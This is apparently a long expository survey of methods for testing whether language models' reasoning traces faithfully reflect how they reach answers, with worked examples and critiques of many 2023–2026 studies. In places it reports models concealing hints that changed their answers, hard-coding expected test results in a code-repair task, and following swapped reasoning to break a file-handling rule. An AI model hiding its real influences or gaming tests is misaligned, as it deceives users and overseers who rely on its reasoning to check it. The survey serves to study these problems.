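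Applying completeness to every step would be too strict a way to close the gap. The prompt could then add nothing about a step beyond what earlier steps contain, but most steps in ordinary reasoning use facts from the prompt, such as the lengths of the legs. The definition would have to distinguish the facts that a step may use from the hint that it should have disclosed, and that requires a judgement about what supports what.

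### Estimating the three conditions

The coin example is easy because it has only two prompts. For a real model, nobody can average over all the prompts that might have led to a given trace, so Jia and colleagues use approximations.

One way to measure sufficiency is to give the trace to a second model and measure that model's uncertainty about the answer. The result depends partly on the second model, because a weak one may fail to follow a good argument, and a strong one may solve the problem itself if the trace restates it.

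The tests for completeness and necessity use masks, which block part of a language model's attention, the mechanism through which it draws on earlier text. Each test compares the model's normal probabilities for the answer with its probabilities under a mask, and measures the change by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. In the completeness test, the answer cannot draw on the prompt, and a small change suggests completeness. In the necessity test, the answer cannot draw on the trace, and a large change suggests necessity.

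The first mask blocks only the direct path from the prompt to the answer. The model uses the prompt while writing the trace, so the activations at the trace's positions can carry information from the prompt that is not in the trace's words. An answer that used this information would seem to come from the trace.

The gradient method calculates how strongly a tiny change to each token (a piece of text) would affect the model's prediction of the answer. Jia and colleagues add up these effects and report the shares that come from the prompt (lower is better) and from the trace (higher is better). These two shares and a remainder from the answer's own tokens add up to 100%, so they are closer to one measurement than two. A longer trace may also have a higher share because it has more tokens to add up.

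### How well the estimates performed

Jia and colleagues checked the measures on the models Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, using GPQA science questions on which a hint had changed the model's answer. Four language models judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint's influence. The traces did so in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for the DeepSeek model.

The entropy and gradient measures also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful. The mask-based measure of necessity differed significantly in the wrong direction, possibly because removing the trace leaves the hint in place. A model that openly follows the hint would give the same answer without its trace, so its trace would seem unnecessary.

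This is a weak test. With only two models, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have an even chance of ranking them correctly. The models also differ in size and training, and possibly in how much they write. The correct ranking was based on whether the models mentioned a hint, which covers only one part of faithfulness and is the kind of special-purpose test the framework was meant to replace.

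The training experiments provide somewhat better evidence. Jia and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. Ordinary training taught it to follow the hints, mostly without mentioning them. Four modified training methods, designed to make the model rely more on its trace, led it to mention the hints much more often and improved its scores on the entropy and gradient measures.

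The match was looser on a code-repair task where models learned to hard-code the expected test results. The method that most reliably led the model to disclose the hard-coding did not have the highest gradient share for the trace. Some of the methods also block learning through the direct path from prompt to answer, and this alone could improve the measures.

Another problem with the KL measures is that they can become very large when the model is almost certain of its answer. Suppose there are two possible answers and a mask reverses their probabilities. If the model was 60% sure, the KL divergence is 0.12 bits. If it was 99.9% sure, the divergence is 9.9 bits, more than 80 times as large, even though the mask reversed the model's preference in both cases. Models often become very confident after training, so Jia and colleagues rely mainly on gradients.

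### Which steps support which

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) scores faithfulness by comparing the steps in the trace that a conclusion needs with the steps that the model relies on when it writes that conclusion. A second score, for efficiency, measures how much of the model's reliance goes to steps that never lead to the answer.

Suppose a trace for the triangle contains these steps:

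1. 5² + 12² = 169.
2. The hypotenuse is √169 = 13.
3. The area is 5 × 12 / 2 = 30.

The model then answers that the perimeter is 30. Another language model draws a graph of which steps support which. Step 2 depends on step 1, and the answer depends on step 2 and the leg lengths given in the problem. Step 3, which calculates the area, doesn't support the answer or any other step, but the area is also 30. If the model copied its answer from step 3, it relied on a step that does not justify the answer.

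For the answer, the information from earlier steps splits into two parts:

- supported part = I(answer; supporting steps | problem)
- unsupported part = I(answer; other steps | problem, supporting steps)

The unfaithfulness score is the unsupported part divided by the sum of the two parts. Liu and colleagues calculate these parts for each reasoning step and add them up to score the whole trace.

Suppose the model gives the answer 30 a probability of 96% when it has all the steps, 80% when it has only step 2, and 10% when it has only the problem. If we treat all other answers as one, the change from 10% to 80% is 1.97 bits, and the change from 80% to 96% is 0.16 bits. The score is 0.16 / (0.16 + 1.97), or 7.5%.

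### What the support score leaves out

Every probability in this calculation is conditioned on the problem text, including any hint in it. If the model copies its answer from a hint, its probabilities are the same with or without the steps. Both parts are then zero, so the score is undefined instead of high. The coin example with the copied answer would therefore not count as unfaithful.

A hint can still raise the score indirectly. Suppose the triangle problem included the answer as a hint, so that the model gave 30 a probability of 60% from the problem alone, and the other two probabilities stayed the same. The supported part would fall to 0.13 bits and the score would rise to 55%, even though the model relied on the area step no more than before.

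Liu and colleagues tested the score by giving Qwen3-30B extra information and telling it not to reveal that information. In one version, they gave the model the answer from its earlier attempt and told it that an expert agreed. In another, they gave it an outline of its earlier reasoning. They used two sets of mathematics problems and one set of questions whose answers combine facts from several documents.

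| Dataset | Part scored | Nothing added | Answer added | Outline added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Answer | 3.1% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| MATH | Whole trace | 17.7% | 17.2% | 18.9% |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Answer | 2.9% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Whole trace | 19.7% | 19.6% | 20.5% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Answer | 5.5% | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Whole trace | 26.0% | 24.2% | 32.8% |

As Liu and colleagues predicted, the hidden answer raised the answer score, and the hidden outline raised the score for the whole trace. But except for the outline on the document questions, the differences are small, and they are averages over many traces, so an answer score of 5% would not show whether a particular trace hides a hint.

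The score also depends on approximations. In theory, the model's probabilities without a step should be an average over everything it might have written there. Liu and colleagues instead delete the step and use the model's prediction from the shortened text, which the model would not normally encounter.

Which model drew the graph made little difference. Three models agreed closely on which steps support which, and the average score for whole traces on MATH ranged only from 19.2% to 20.9%. The format of the steps mattered more. When Qwen3-30B wrote freely and another model divided its text into steps, the average answer score on MATH with nothing added rose from 3.1% to 9.2%, and the score for the whole trace rose from 17.7% to 27.8%. The hidden answer still raised the answer score, so comparisons within one format may be meaningful even though the absolute values are not.

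The definition also has difficulty with repeated work, because it requires the smallest set of steps that supports a conclusion and there may be more than one such set. If a trace finds the hypotenuse by calculation and then confirms it by recognising the 5-12-13 triangle, either step supports the answer. The graph keeps only one of them, so any extra information the model gets from the other counts as unsupported.

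### Consistency across changed prompts

Faithfulness can also be defined by the model's behaviour alone. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats it as agreement between a trace and what the model does on related prompts. A tester identifies the factors that the trace presents as decisive, changes them in the prompt and runs the model again. The trace scores 0 (consistent) if it explains the difference between the two results, and −1 otherwise.

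This can catch the invented derivation in the coin example. According to the trace, the answer was 4 because the cosine was 0.8. The tester changes the angle so that the cosine is 0.6 and leaves the hint at 4. By the trace's reasoning, the answer should now be 3, but the model still answers 4.

The hard part is choosing the right change and deciding what the trace implies about it. Pres and colleagues accept that their framework could seem only to move the problem to these choices. They argue that recognising an inconsistency is easier than specifying the right behaviour, and suggest using language models as judges. But a trace that mentions six factors does not specify what should happen when two of them change, so different judges may expect different results.

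A model can also be consistent in unhelpful ways. Pres and colleagues give the example of a model so cautious that it never contradicts itself. A model that declined every question, explaining that it could not be sure, would pass the test. Passing shows only that the trace predicts the model's behaviour on the prompts tested. Concluding that the trace also describes the model's reasoning process requires assuming that the same behaviour means the same reasoning, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg identified in earlier work.

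A simpler version inserts a word into the input and, if the prediction changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that word. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that a model could pass every time by repeating the whole input as its explanation. The test also counts a word as important if it moves a prediction from 49% to 51%, but not if it moves one from 1% to 49%.

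One proposed measure of faithfulness is the correlation between how far each word shifts the model's probabilities and whether the explanation mentions it. A model that mentions every word gets no credit under this measure. On one set of common-sense questions, Llama 2 70B left out the important word in only 24.1% of cases, its best result on the three datasets, but the correlation was 0.083 because it mentioned unimportant words almost as often as important ones. On a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, it left out the important word in 29.3% of cases, but the correlation was higher, at 0.411.

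Siegel and colleagues call this explanatory faithfulness, because the explanation has to reflect the decision. Causal faithfulness also requires the prediction to depend on the reasoning, so it applies only when the model writes the reasoning first. A good explanation written after the answer can therefore have explanatory faithfulness but not causal faithfulness, which is one reason results from different studies are hard to compare.

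### Obstacles to a computable definition

None of these definitions captures what people want from a faithful trace and can also be calculated for an ordinary run. The basic obstacle is that researchers cannot directly observe the true process. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) partly avoids this problem by studying artificial tasks in which the right intermediate step is known.

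Suppose a model must add 3 to a number and then double the result, so that 5 becomes 8 and then 16. A model that writes 8 and 16 has given the right steps, but it may have found 16 directly and filled in the 8 to fit. A researcher can test this by changing the 8 to 10. A model that works step by step then answers 20, while one that ignores the written step still answers 16. The test separates the two cases clearly only because the task is so simple. Most real problems have many valid solutions, and knowing one of them does not show which one the model used.

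Editing a trace to test whether the model relies on it can also mislead, because the edited text may be something the model would never write. Barez and colleagues warn that the model may then behave unpredictably because the text is strange, not because the deleted or altered step was important. Conversely, a model that relies on its trace may notice a planted mistake and correct it, which makes the trace seem unnecessary.

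The results also depend on where one step ends and the next begins. If two sentences in a trace both give the hypotenuse as 13, deleting either one may leave the answer unchanged, so a test that deletes one sentence at a time would class both as irrelevant. Deleting them together as one step could show that the answer depends on them.

Finally, the more direct measures take a lot of computation. For a trace of ten steps, the support-graph score needs about 22 extra model runs, two for each step and two for the answer, as well as a capable model to draw the graph. Barez and colleagues note that the most detailed methods for analysing activations scale poorly, while methods that need less computation, such as probes, are coarse or show only correlation. Most of these methods examine one token at a time, but a reasoning step usually spans many words.

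Masks and gradients require access to the model's weights, which users of a commercial model do not have. Jia and colleagues suggest running the mask-based measures on an open model instead, using the commercial model's prompt, trace and answer. But the necessity measure would then show whether the open model needs the trace. If the open model can solve the problem from the prompt alone, the trace will seem unnecessary even if the commercial model depended on it.

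To reduce the computation needed to check new traces, Barez and colleagues propose training a verifier on pairs of traces for the same prompt, one that the model used to reach its answer and one that only looks plausible. But somebody would first have to establish which trace in each pair the model had used, and it is an open question whether the text of the two kinds differs in a way that a verifier could learn.

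## Running a faithfulness test on a trace

Nobody can yet compute faithfulness for an ordinary run, so researchers use narrower tests. They change the prompt, the trace or the model's weights, then check for one particular effect.

| Test | What the tester changes | What the tester checks | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint test | The prompt | Whether the trace mentions a hint that changed the answer | The raw trace |
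| Step removal | One step of the trace | Whether the answer shifts | A way to give the model an edited trace |
| Unlearning | The weights | Whether the answer without reasoning changes | The weights, and hardware to train them |
| Swapped reasoning | All the reasoning before an action | Whether the action follows the new reasoning | A way to insert reasoning before the action |

### The hint test

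Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. The usual version has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a line stating that a Stanford professor prefers B.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint. The score is the share of traces that do.

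In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues ran the test on two reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged about 25% of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both models are now old, and newer measurements vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions and found rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its 2025 figure. But the two studies used different versions of the model and different instructions for the judge, so the higher score doesn't show that the model became more open.

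The result also depends on which text the tester reads. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but it could also be missing because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the answer would not learn about most of the hints.

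A high score means readers of the model's traces would usually find out about hints of the kind tested. It is not evidence that the rest of the trace is accurate, or that the model would disclose other influences. A low score means such hints often change answers without being mentioned in the trace.

If a model's answers vary between runs, it will sometimes switch to the hinted option by chance, and then there is no influence to acknowledge. Asking the question several times without the hint shows how often this happens.

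### What counts as acknowledging a hint

Someone has to decide whether a trace acknowledges the hint, and the result depends heavily on how they do it. For *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), three methods classified the same 10,276 traces:

- A search for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found acknowledgements in 74.4%.
- The same search, followed by a vote of three models on the traces without a match, gave 82.6%.
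- Claude Sonnet 4, which had to judge whether the hint was a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%.

The gap between the last two methods depends on the kind of hint:

| The hint | Search and vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| An earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| The answer in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Improperly obtained information | 88.4% | 79.4% |
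| The answer in grading code | 80.6% | 77.7% |

For opinion hints, 883 traces passed the search and vote but failed Claude Sonnet 4's check, while only two did the reverse. A trace might mention that a professor suggested B but then argue for B on other grounds, and a strict judge may decide that it never presents the professor's opinion as a reason.

The choice of method also changes which models rank highest. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by search and vote, but seventh by Claude Sonnet 4. OLMo-3.1-32B ranks ninth by search and vote and third by Claude Sonnet 4.

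Young doesn't claim that any of the methods is right. The figures for the pattern search are also inconsistent, because the published rates for the five kinds of hint imply an overall rate of about 82%, not 74.4%. Anyone who publishes a hint score should include the exact classifier and its prompt, and check a sample by hand.

Claude Sonnet 4 labelled all the traces for $48.99, about half a cent each. Producing the traces takes more work than labelling them, because only about a third of the 29,880 hinted runs ended in a switch to the hinted answer.

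### Whether leaving out a hint is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace can omit a hint and still be faithful. A trace compresses a computation spread across the whole network, so it has to leave some of it out. On this view, a missing hint may show only that the trace is incomplete.

They first reproduced the usual result. Three small models omitted the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it had changed their answer. Then they replaced each of these traces with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so a good number of the traces had affected the answer even though they left out the hint.

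They also propose a measure called faithful@k, the chance that at least one of *k* traces mentions the hint. For each question they sample 128 runs and keep the *n* runs that end in the hinted answer. If *c* of those mention the hint, then, with C counting combinations as before:

faithful@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Suppose 100 runs follow the hint and 10 of them mention it. Then faithful@1 is 10%, but faithful@16 is 84%.

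With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B reached almost 90% at 16 traces, while the two small Llama models stayed below 50%. Extra traces made little difference for these three models when the hint was in the question's metadata or was a set of black squares beside an option. Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, improved with extra traces for all three kinds of hint.

Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign of incompleteness, since the model can report the hint but often doesn't. However, faithful@k rises with *k* whenever any trace mentions the hint. The metric also magnifies a judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly found a mention in 5% of traces, it would find at least one among 16 traces 56% of the time.

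This is a concern here because only 36% of the mentions their judge reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated some of their other tests on traces with no hint words, and the findings held, but they don't describe such a check for faithful@k. The flat results for two kinds of hint suggest that the judge did not report mentions everywhere, though its error rate could differ between hints.

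Their strongest evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can reach the answer. The tester combines questions and traces and records the probability of the hinted option:

1. Use the plain question with the trace written for it. This is the baseline.
2. Add the hint to the question but keep the trace. The change is the direct effect.
3. Use the plain question with the trace written under the hint. The change from the baseline is the indirect effect, which passes through the trace.

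For example, if the probability is 5% at baseline, 25% with the hint added and 45% with the other trace, the direct effect is 20 points and the indirect effect is 40. With the professor hint, the three small models showed an indirect effect on every dataset, so the traces helped to produce the answers even without mentioning the hint.

That refutes the claim that a trace without the hint is mere decoration, but the criticism is still partly right. Like the invented derivation with the cosine of 0.8, such a trace leads to the answer without showing the reader that the answer depended on the hint. A high faithful@16 also doesn't help a user who sees only one trace. It is safest to report a hint score as the rate at which traces disclose the hint.

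### The step-removal test

In 2023 Lanham and colleagues tested Claude models by cutting traces short, inserting mistakes into them, rewording them or replacing them with filler. The answer depended on the trace much more in some tasks than in others.

To test individual steps:

1. Split the trace into *n* steps and record *p*, the probability the model gives its answer after reading all of them.
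2. Delete step *i*, give the model the remaining steps, and have it answer at once. Record *pᵢ*, the new probability of the original answer.
3. Restore the step and repeat for the others.
4. Average the shifts:

average shift = (|*p* − *p*₁| + |*p* − *p*₂| + … + |*p* − *pₙ*|) / *n*

Suppose a trace for the triangle has three steps, and the model assigns a 98% probability to the answer 30 when given all three.

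| Deleted step | Probability of 30 | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| 5² + 12² = 169 | 97% | 0.01 |
| √169 = 13 | 95% | 0.03 |
| 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 | 60% | 0.38 |

The average shift is 0.42 / 3 = 0.14, and nearly all of it comes from the step that contains the answer. Deleting the square root has little effect because the last step repeats the 13. But the model may well have needed the square root to find the 13.

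How the tester handles the later steps therefore changes what the test measures. Keeping them, as here, tests whether the answer depends on one piece of text when all the rest stays in place. Cutting them off tests whether the earlier steps are already enough to reach the answer. Having the model write new ones shows whether the change spreads through the reasoning, but the model may also recover from the change.

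A large shift is evidence that the answer depends on the text of the step. A small shift may mean that the step repeats something, that the model can work it out again, or that the model never used it. The test takes little compute because it needs only *n* + 1 short answers per trace and no new reasoning. Measuring probabilities requires a model that outputs them, but a tester can instead count how often the answer changes.

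### A normalized score

Raw shifts are hard to compare across models because confident models are harder to shift. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) propose normalized logit difference decay (NLDD). They corrupt one step, cut off everything after it, and compare margins. The margin is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for the best wrong one.

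NLDD = 100 × (clean margin − corrupted margin) / |clean margin|

NLDD is the percentage of the margin that the model loses when a step is corrupted. If the margin falls from 8 to 2, NLDD is 75. If it falls from 8 to −2, a wrong answer now scores higher than the correct one, and NLDD is 125. NLDD can become very large if the original margin was small. The method also divides both margins by a constant for each model, to make models comparable, but this constant cancels out in the formula.

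The table shows the average NLDD of three models on school mathematics (GSM8K) and on logic puzzles with invented words (PrOntoQA). All three answered at least 99% of these questions correctly.

| Model | School mathematics | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 96.1 | 84.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.5 | −52.5 |

A negative score means that the corrupted trace made the model more confident in the right answer. A margin that grows by half when a step changes depends on the trace, which counts against Ye and colleagues' conclusion that Gemma's reasoning on the puzzles rationalizes an answer it already had. The corruption turns statements such as "Every wumpus is a zumpus" into "No wumpus is a zumpus", and the added "no" might make the model more likely to answer "False", which is sometimes right.

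They also report a "reasoning horizon" 70 to 85% of the way through a trace, after which steps have little influence and developers could cut them. They place it at the step with the highest average NLDD, but any series of numbers has a highest value, so a peak doesn't show that later steps have little influence. Only three of the nine combinations of model and task peak between 70 and 85% of the way through, and two peak at the last step. This is weak support for cutting the end of a trace.

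### A test that needs only an API

Most commercial models don't reveal raw scores. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, describe a test that uses only text and costs $1 to $2 per model and task. It measures two things:

- **Necessity** is how often deleting a single sentence changes the answer.
- **Sufficiency** is how often the model gives its original answer when it sees only one sentence of the trace.

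The score is necessity × (1 − sufficiency). It is high when each sentence matters and none is enough alone. The table gives results for four of the 16 models on school mathematics and on classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

| Model | Mathematics: necessity | Mathematics: sufficiency | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.5% | 1.7% | 88.3% | 1.6% |
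| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 92.5% | 6.7% | 35.6% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | 80.3% | 0.1% | 98.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.8% | 88.7% | 14.8% | 91.4% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most leading models write decorative reasoning, while reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks produces traces that the model uses. The result for o4-mini on reviews casts doubt on this. When it saw a single sentence, o4-mini matched its original answer only 1.6% of the time, whereas guessing between the two possible answers would match about half the time. This suggests that it often gave no usable answer. If the same happened when a sentence was missing, its high necessity would be an artefact too.

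Kimi-K2.5 scored 0% on reviews in three formats that asked for an answer without reasoning. The paper takes this as proof that the model cannot work without its trace, but guessing would score about 50%, so missing answers may explain the result. Testers should count missing answers separately and send back the unedited trace as a control.

Low necessity is also to be expected on an easy task. The model still has the review, and it doesn't need a trace to see that "very, very slow" is a complaint. Necessity for Claude Opus rose from 3% to 35% when reviews contained both praise and criticism. A low score on simple questions therefore doesn't predict how the model uses its trace on hard ones.

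### Edits the model would never write

An edit such as changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32" can shift the answer just because the text is unusual for the model, so Ye and colleagues filter their edits. A corrupted step may differ from the original by at most two tokens in length. Its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is to the model, may be at most 1.5 times the original's in mathematics and 3.5 times on the other tasks, though the higher limit still admits fairly odd text. They also create paraphrases that keep a step's meaning. If a harmless paraphrase shifts the answer as much as an error does, the test is measuring sensitivity to wording.

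Bogdan and colleagues avoid handwritten edits by having the model continue from a given point in the trace about 100 times, then comparing where the continuations lead. The text is natural because the model writes all of it, but testing every sentence in a ten-sentence trace would need about 1,000 continuations.

Han, Lee and Do (2026) report in *RFEval* that some commercial providers verify a signature on a model's reasoning, which makes it hard to submit an edited version. When they put the reasoning into the conversation instead, the models often treated it as something the user had written, so an answer that ignores it is weak evidence of how the model treats its own reasoning.

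### Unlearning a step from the weights

Deleting a sentence from the trace doesn't delete the knowledge from the model. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore change the weights:

1. Ask the question with and without reasoning, and keep it only if the two answers match.
2. Split the trace into sentences.
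3. Train a copy of the model for five rounds to find the content words of one sentence less likely, while keeping its behaviour on other text close to the original.
4. Ask the copy the question without reasoning and record whether the answer changes.
5. Start again from the original model for the next sentence.

A trace counts as faithful if unlearning at least one of its sentences changes the answer. A finer score measures how much the probability of the original answer drops after unlearning. In an early version of the study, with four small models and four datasets, 22 to 71% of traces were faithful by the first measure. Inserting a mistake into the text changed the answer in 16 to 65% of cases. Unlearning gave the higher figure in 12 of the 16 comparisons.

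The main difficulty is that training a model to forget one sentence can disturb other knowledge. Tutek and colleagues checked 20 other questions from the same dataset each time. On average, 94.8 to 99.5% of the answers stayed the same, and general knowledge scores barely changed.

Small disturbances still add up when any sentence can make a trace pass. For Llama-3.2-3B on OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, 3.9% of the other answers changed. With five sentences per trace and independent effects, side effects alone would change at least one answer in 18% of cases:

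1 − 0.961⁵ = 18%

The observed figure was 68.6%, so side effects of this size explain only part of it. But the tested question is about the same topic as the forgotten sentence, so the damage could be greater on that question than on the others.

Unlearning an unrelated sentence would not control for this, so a better comparison is to unlearn a sentence that is on the same topic but not in the trace. Wang and colleagues used a similar control in their test of shared concepts. They found that removing the same number of other active concepts had almost no effect on the answer's probability.

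The more thoroughly a sentence was unlearned, the more often the answer changed, with a correlation of 0.935. Tutek and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the traces are generally faithful. But side effects of the unlearning would produce the same pattern, since stronger training also does more damage.

If the controls hold, a pass is good evidence that the model uses the knowledge in that sentence even when it writes no reasoning. A fail is inconclusive because the unlearning may not have worked, or the model may have another route to the answer. The test also excludes every question on which writing a trace changes the answer, and the trace matters most on those questions. It requires access to the model's weights and a separate training run for each sentence, so it takes far more compute than any other test here.

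### Project Ariadne and planted errors

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, applies the idea of changing a step to agents. The procedure is:

1. Record the agent's trace and answer.
2. Have a model rewrite one step so that it contradicts the original.
3. Run the agent again from that step, with new later steps.
4. Have another model rate the similarity of the two answers from 0 to 1.

The faithfulness score is 1 minus the similarity. The method records a violation if the similarity is above a threshold despite a strong edit. Khanzadeh tested an agent based on GPT-4o, always reversed the first step, and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rate similarity.

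| Questions | Average score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

In one case, the edited step was a denial that humans cause climate change, but the final answer was almost identical to the original (similarity 0.97). Khanzadeh calls this causal decoupling and concludes that the agent's reasoning on factual questions is theatre.

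The figures are hard to interpret. The study describes 500 questions, but the overall violation rate of 76.7% comes from 30 traces, and the rates of 92% and 96% for two categories can't both come from so few traces. The threshold values are also missing. Similarity is a crude measure, because two long answers can share most of their content and differ on the one point that matters.

The larger problem is that an agent should reject a false statement about the climate. Khanzadeh reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original view. Such an open correction is faithful, but it scores close to 0.

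A tester has to read the new steps to tell the cases apart:

| After the planted error, the agent … | What this suggests |
|---|---|
| Carries the error into its answer | The answer depends on the step |
| Points out the error and returns to its first answer | The new trace accurately describes a correction |
| Returns to its first answer without comment | The written steps don't explain the new answer |
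| Reaches the answer by steps that don't involve the error | The step was not needed |

Even a silent return doesn't prove that the original trace was unfaithful. The agent may have used the correct statement in the first run and recalled the fact from memory in the second.

Han and colleagues build part of this distinction into their benchmark of 7,186 tasks. They insert a flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. The model may later change its position only if it identifies the flaw. Across 12 open models, 49.7% of outputs failed the full test, mostly because the model changed its position without explaining why.

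However, the full test also requires the model's reasoning or answer to reach a different position than it did without the flawed argument. A model that spots the flaw, explains it and returns to its original answer therefore fails. A tester who wants to know how often models correct errors openly would have to use the consistency result alone.

The two tests also gave different results for reinforcement learning. Han and colleagues found that adding it tended to lower their faithfulness score, while Basu and Chakraborty found the highest scores in models trained with it. Both results could be true of the same model, because a model can depend on every sentence it writes and still fail to explain why it rejects an argument.

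### Testing what an agent does

Researchers designed most of these tests for questions with short answers. There is still little direct evidence on agents that take actions, and even Khanzadeh's study of agents describes no tool calls.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, provide some. Their agent has to move unlocked log files into an archive without touching locked ones. From time to time, a message announces that a file's lock has changed but doesn't give its new state, so the agent has to work that out from the history. To test whether the agent acts on its reasoning, they swap the reasoning between two nearly identical situations:

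1. Save the run just before a decision.
2. Make a copy in which one file has the opposite lock status.
3. Have the model write its reasoning for each version.
4. Give each version the reasoning written for the other, and record the next command.

The table shows how often the agent moved the file when its lock had not changed since the start.

| History | Reasoning written for | Qwen3-8B, 114 pairs | Qwen3.5-9B, 104 pairs |
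|---|---|---|---|
| File locked | File locked | 0 | 0 |
| File locked | File unlocked | 43 | 41 |
| File unlocked | File unlocked | 45 | 41 |

With the swapped reasoning, the agents broke the rule and moved a locked file almost as often as they had correctly moved an unlocked one. Their actions followed the reasoning even though the history showed that the file was locked. When the lock had changed once during the run, the swap still made Qwen3-8B move the locked file more often, in 39 of 122 pairs instead of 4. It had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B, which did so in 12 of 303 pairs instead of 7.

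Changing only the sentences about the lock altered the move in just one pair, so a tester who edited single statements would have concluded that the reasoning hardly mattered. The agent seems to have followed the plan in the rest of the trace, which the edit left in place. Swapping traces also avoids strange text, because the model wrote both.

A program can compare the commands, so the test needs no judge. Each pair requires two rounds of reasoning and four short completions, and the tester must be able to insert reasoning before the command. A clear effect shows that the action depends on the reasoning supplied, but it doesn't show how the model came to write that reasoning. The evidence so far comes from two fairly small models from one developer, tested in a very simple environment.

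*Breaking the Chain* (2026) describes a related test for a single tool call. The model first fills in an intermediate result, such as a list of true-or-false judgements, and then passes it to a tool that calculates the decision. The tester replaces the list and checks whether the tool call contains the new values. Because the tool does the calculation, a mismatch can't be a calculation error, but it could be a correction. For example, if a refund agent lists a customer as eligible and the tester changes this to "not eligible", the agent may have good reason to send the original value if it can still see the booking record.

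## Testing whether a faithfulness metric works

To test whether a metric measures faithfulness, researchers need traces already known to be faithful or unfaithful, but the process that produced the answer is hidden.

### Where the labels come from

Researchers have three main ways of labelling traces without observing the process:

| Source of labels | How a trace gets its label | Main weakness |
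|---|---|---|
| Human annotation | People read the trace and look for signs of unfaithfulness | They see only the text |
| Planted cues | A hint changes the answer and the trace doesn't mention it | The answer may have changed by chance, and the label covers only one kind of unfaithfulness |
| Edited models | A researcher inserts a false fact that determines the reason for the answer | The edit may fail, and the method suits only simple reasons |

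Only human annotation works on ordinary traces. The other two methods give researchers more control over what caused the answer, but only in artificial situations.

Researchers can also build tasks whose output reveals which intermediate results the model must have calculated. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that labels from such tasks, like labels from annotators, are specific to the tasks they were made for. A metric that does well on one set of labels may therefore fail on another.

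### Diagnosticity

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) introduced diagnosticity as a way to compare metrics. Diagnosticity is the probability that a metric gives a better score to the more faithful of two explanations of the same prediction. In practice, it is the share of such pairs that the metric ranks correctly.

Suppose a metric scores four pairs as follows:

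| Pair | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation | Ranked correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | No |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | No, a tie |

Its diagnosticity is 2/4, or 50%.

Chan and colleagues studied explanations made up of scores for how much each word of a text mattered to a classifier. They paired random scores, as the unfaithful explanation, with the output of an established explanation method, as the faithful one. They could not be certain that every pair was the right way round, but they proved that this has little effect on the estimate. If each pair has at most a 5% chance of being the wrong way round, the estimate is off by at most 5 percentage points.

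For the language model BERT, the six metrics tested had average diagnosticities from 8% to 77%. The 8% metric checks whether deleting the most important word flips the prediction. Deleting one word seldom flips it, whichever explanation is used to choose the word, so the two explanations in most pairs tie. A metric that always produced ties would score 0% even though it didn't favor unfaithful explanations, so a score of 50% matches guessing only when ties are rare.

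Telling an explanation from random numbers is also an easy test. It may favour some metrics, because one of the explanation methods ranks words by deleting them, and the metrics also work by deleting words.

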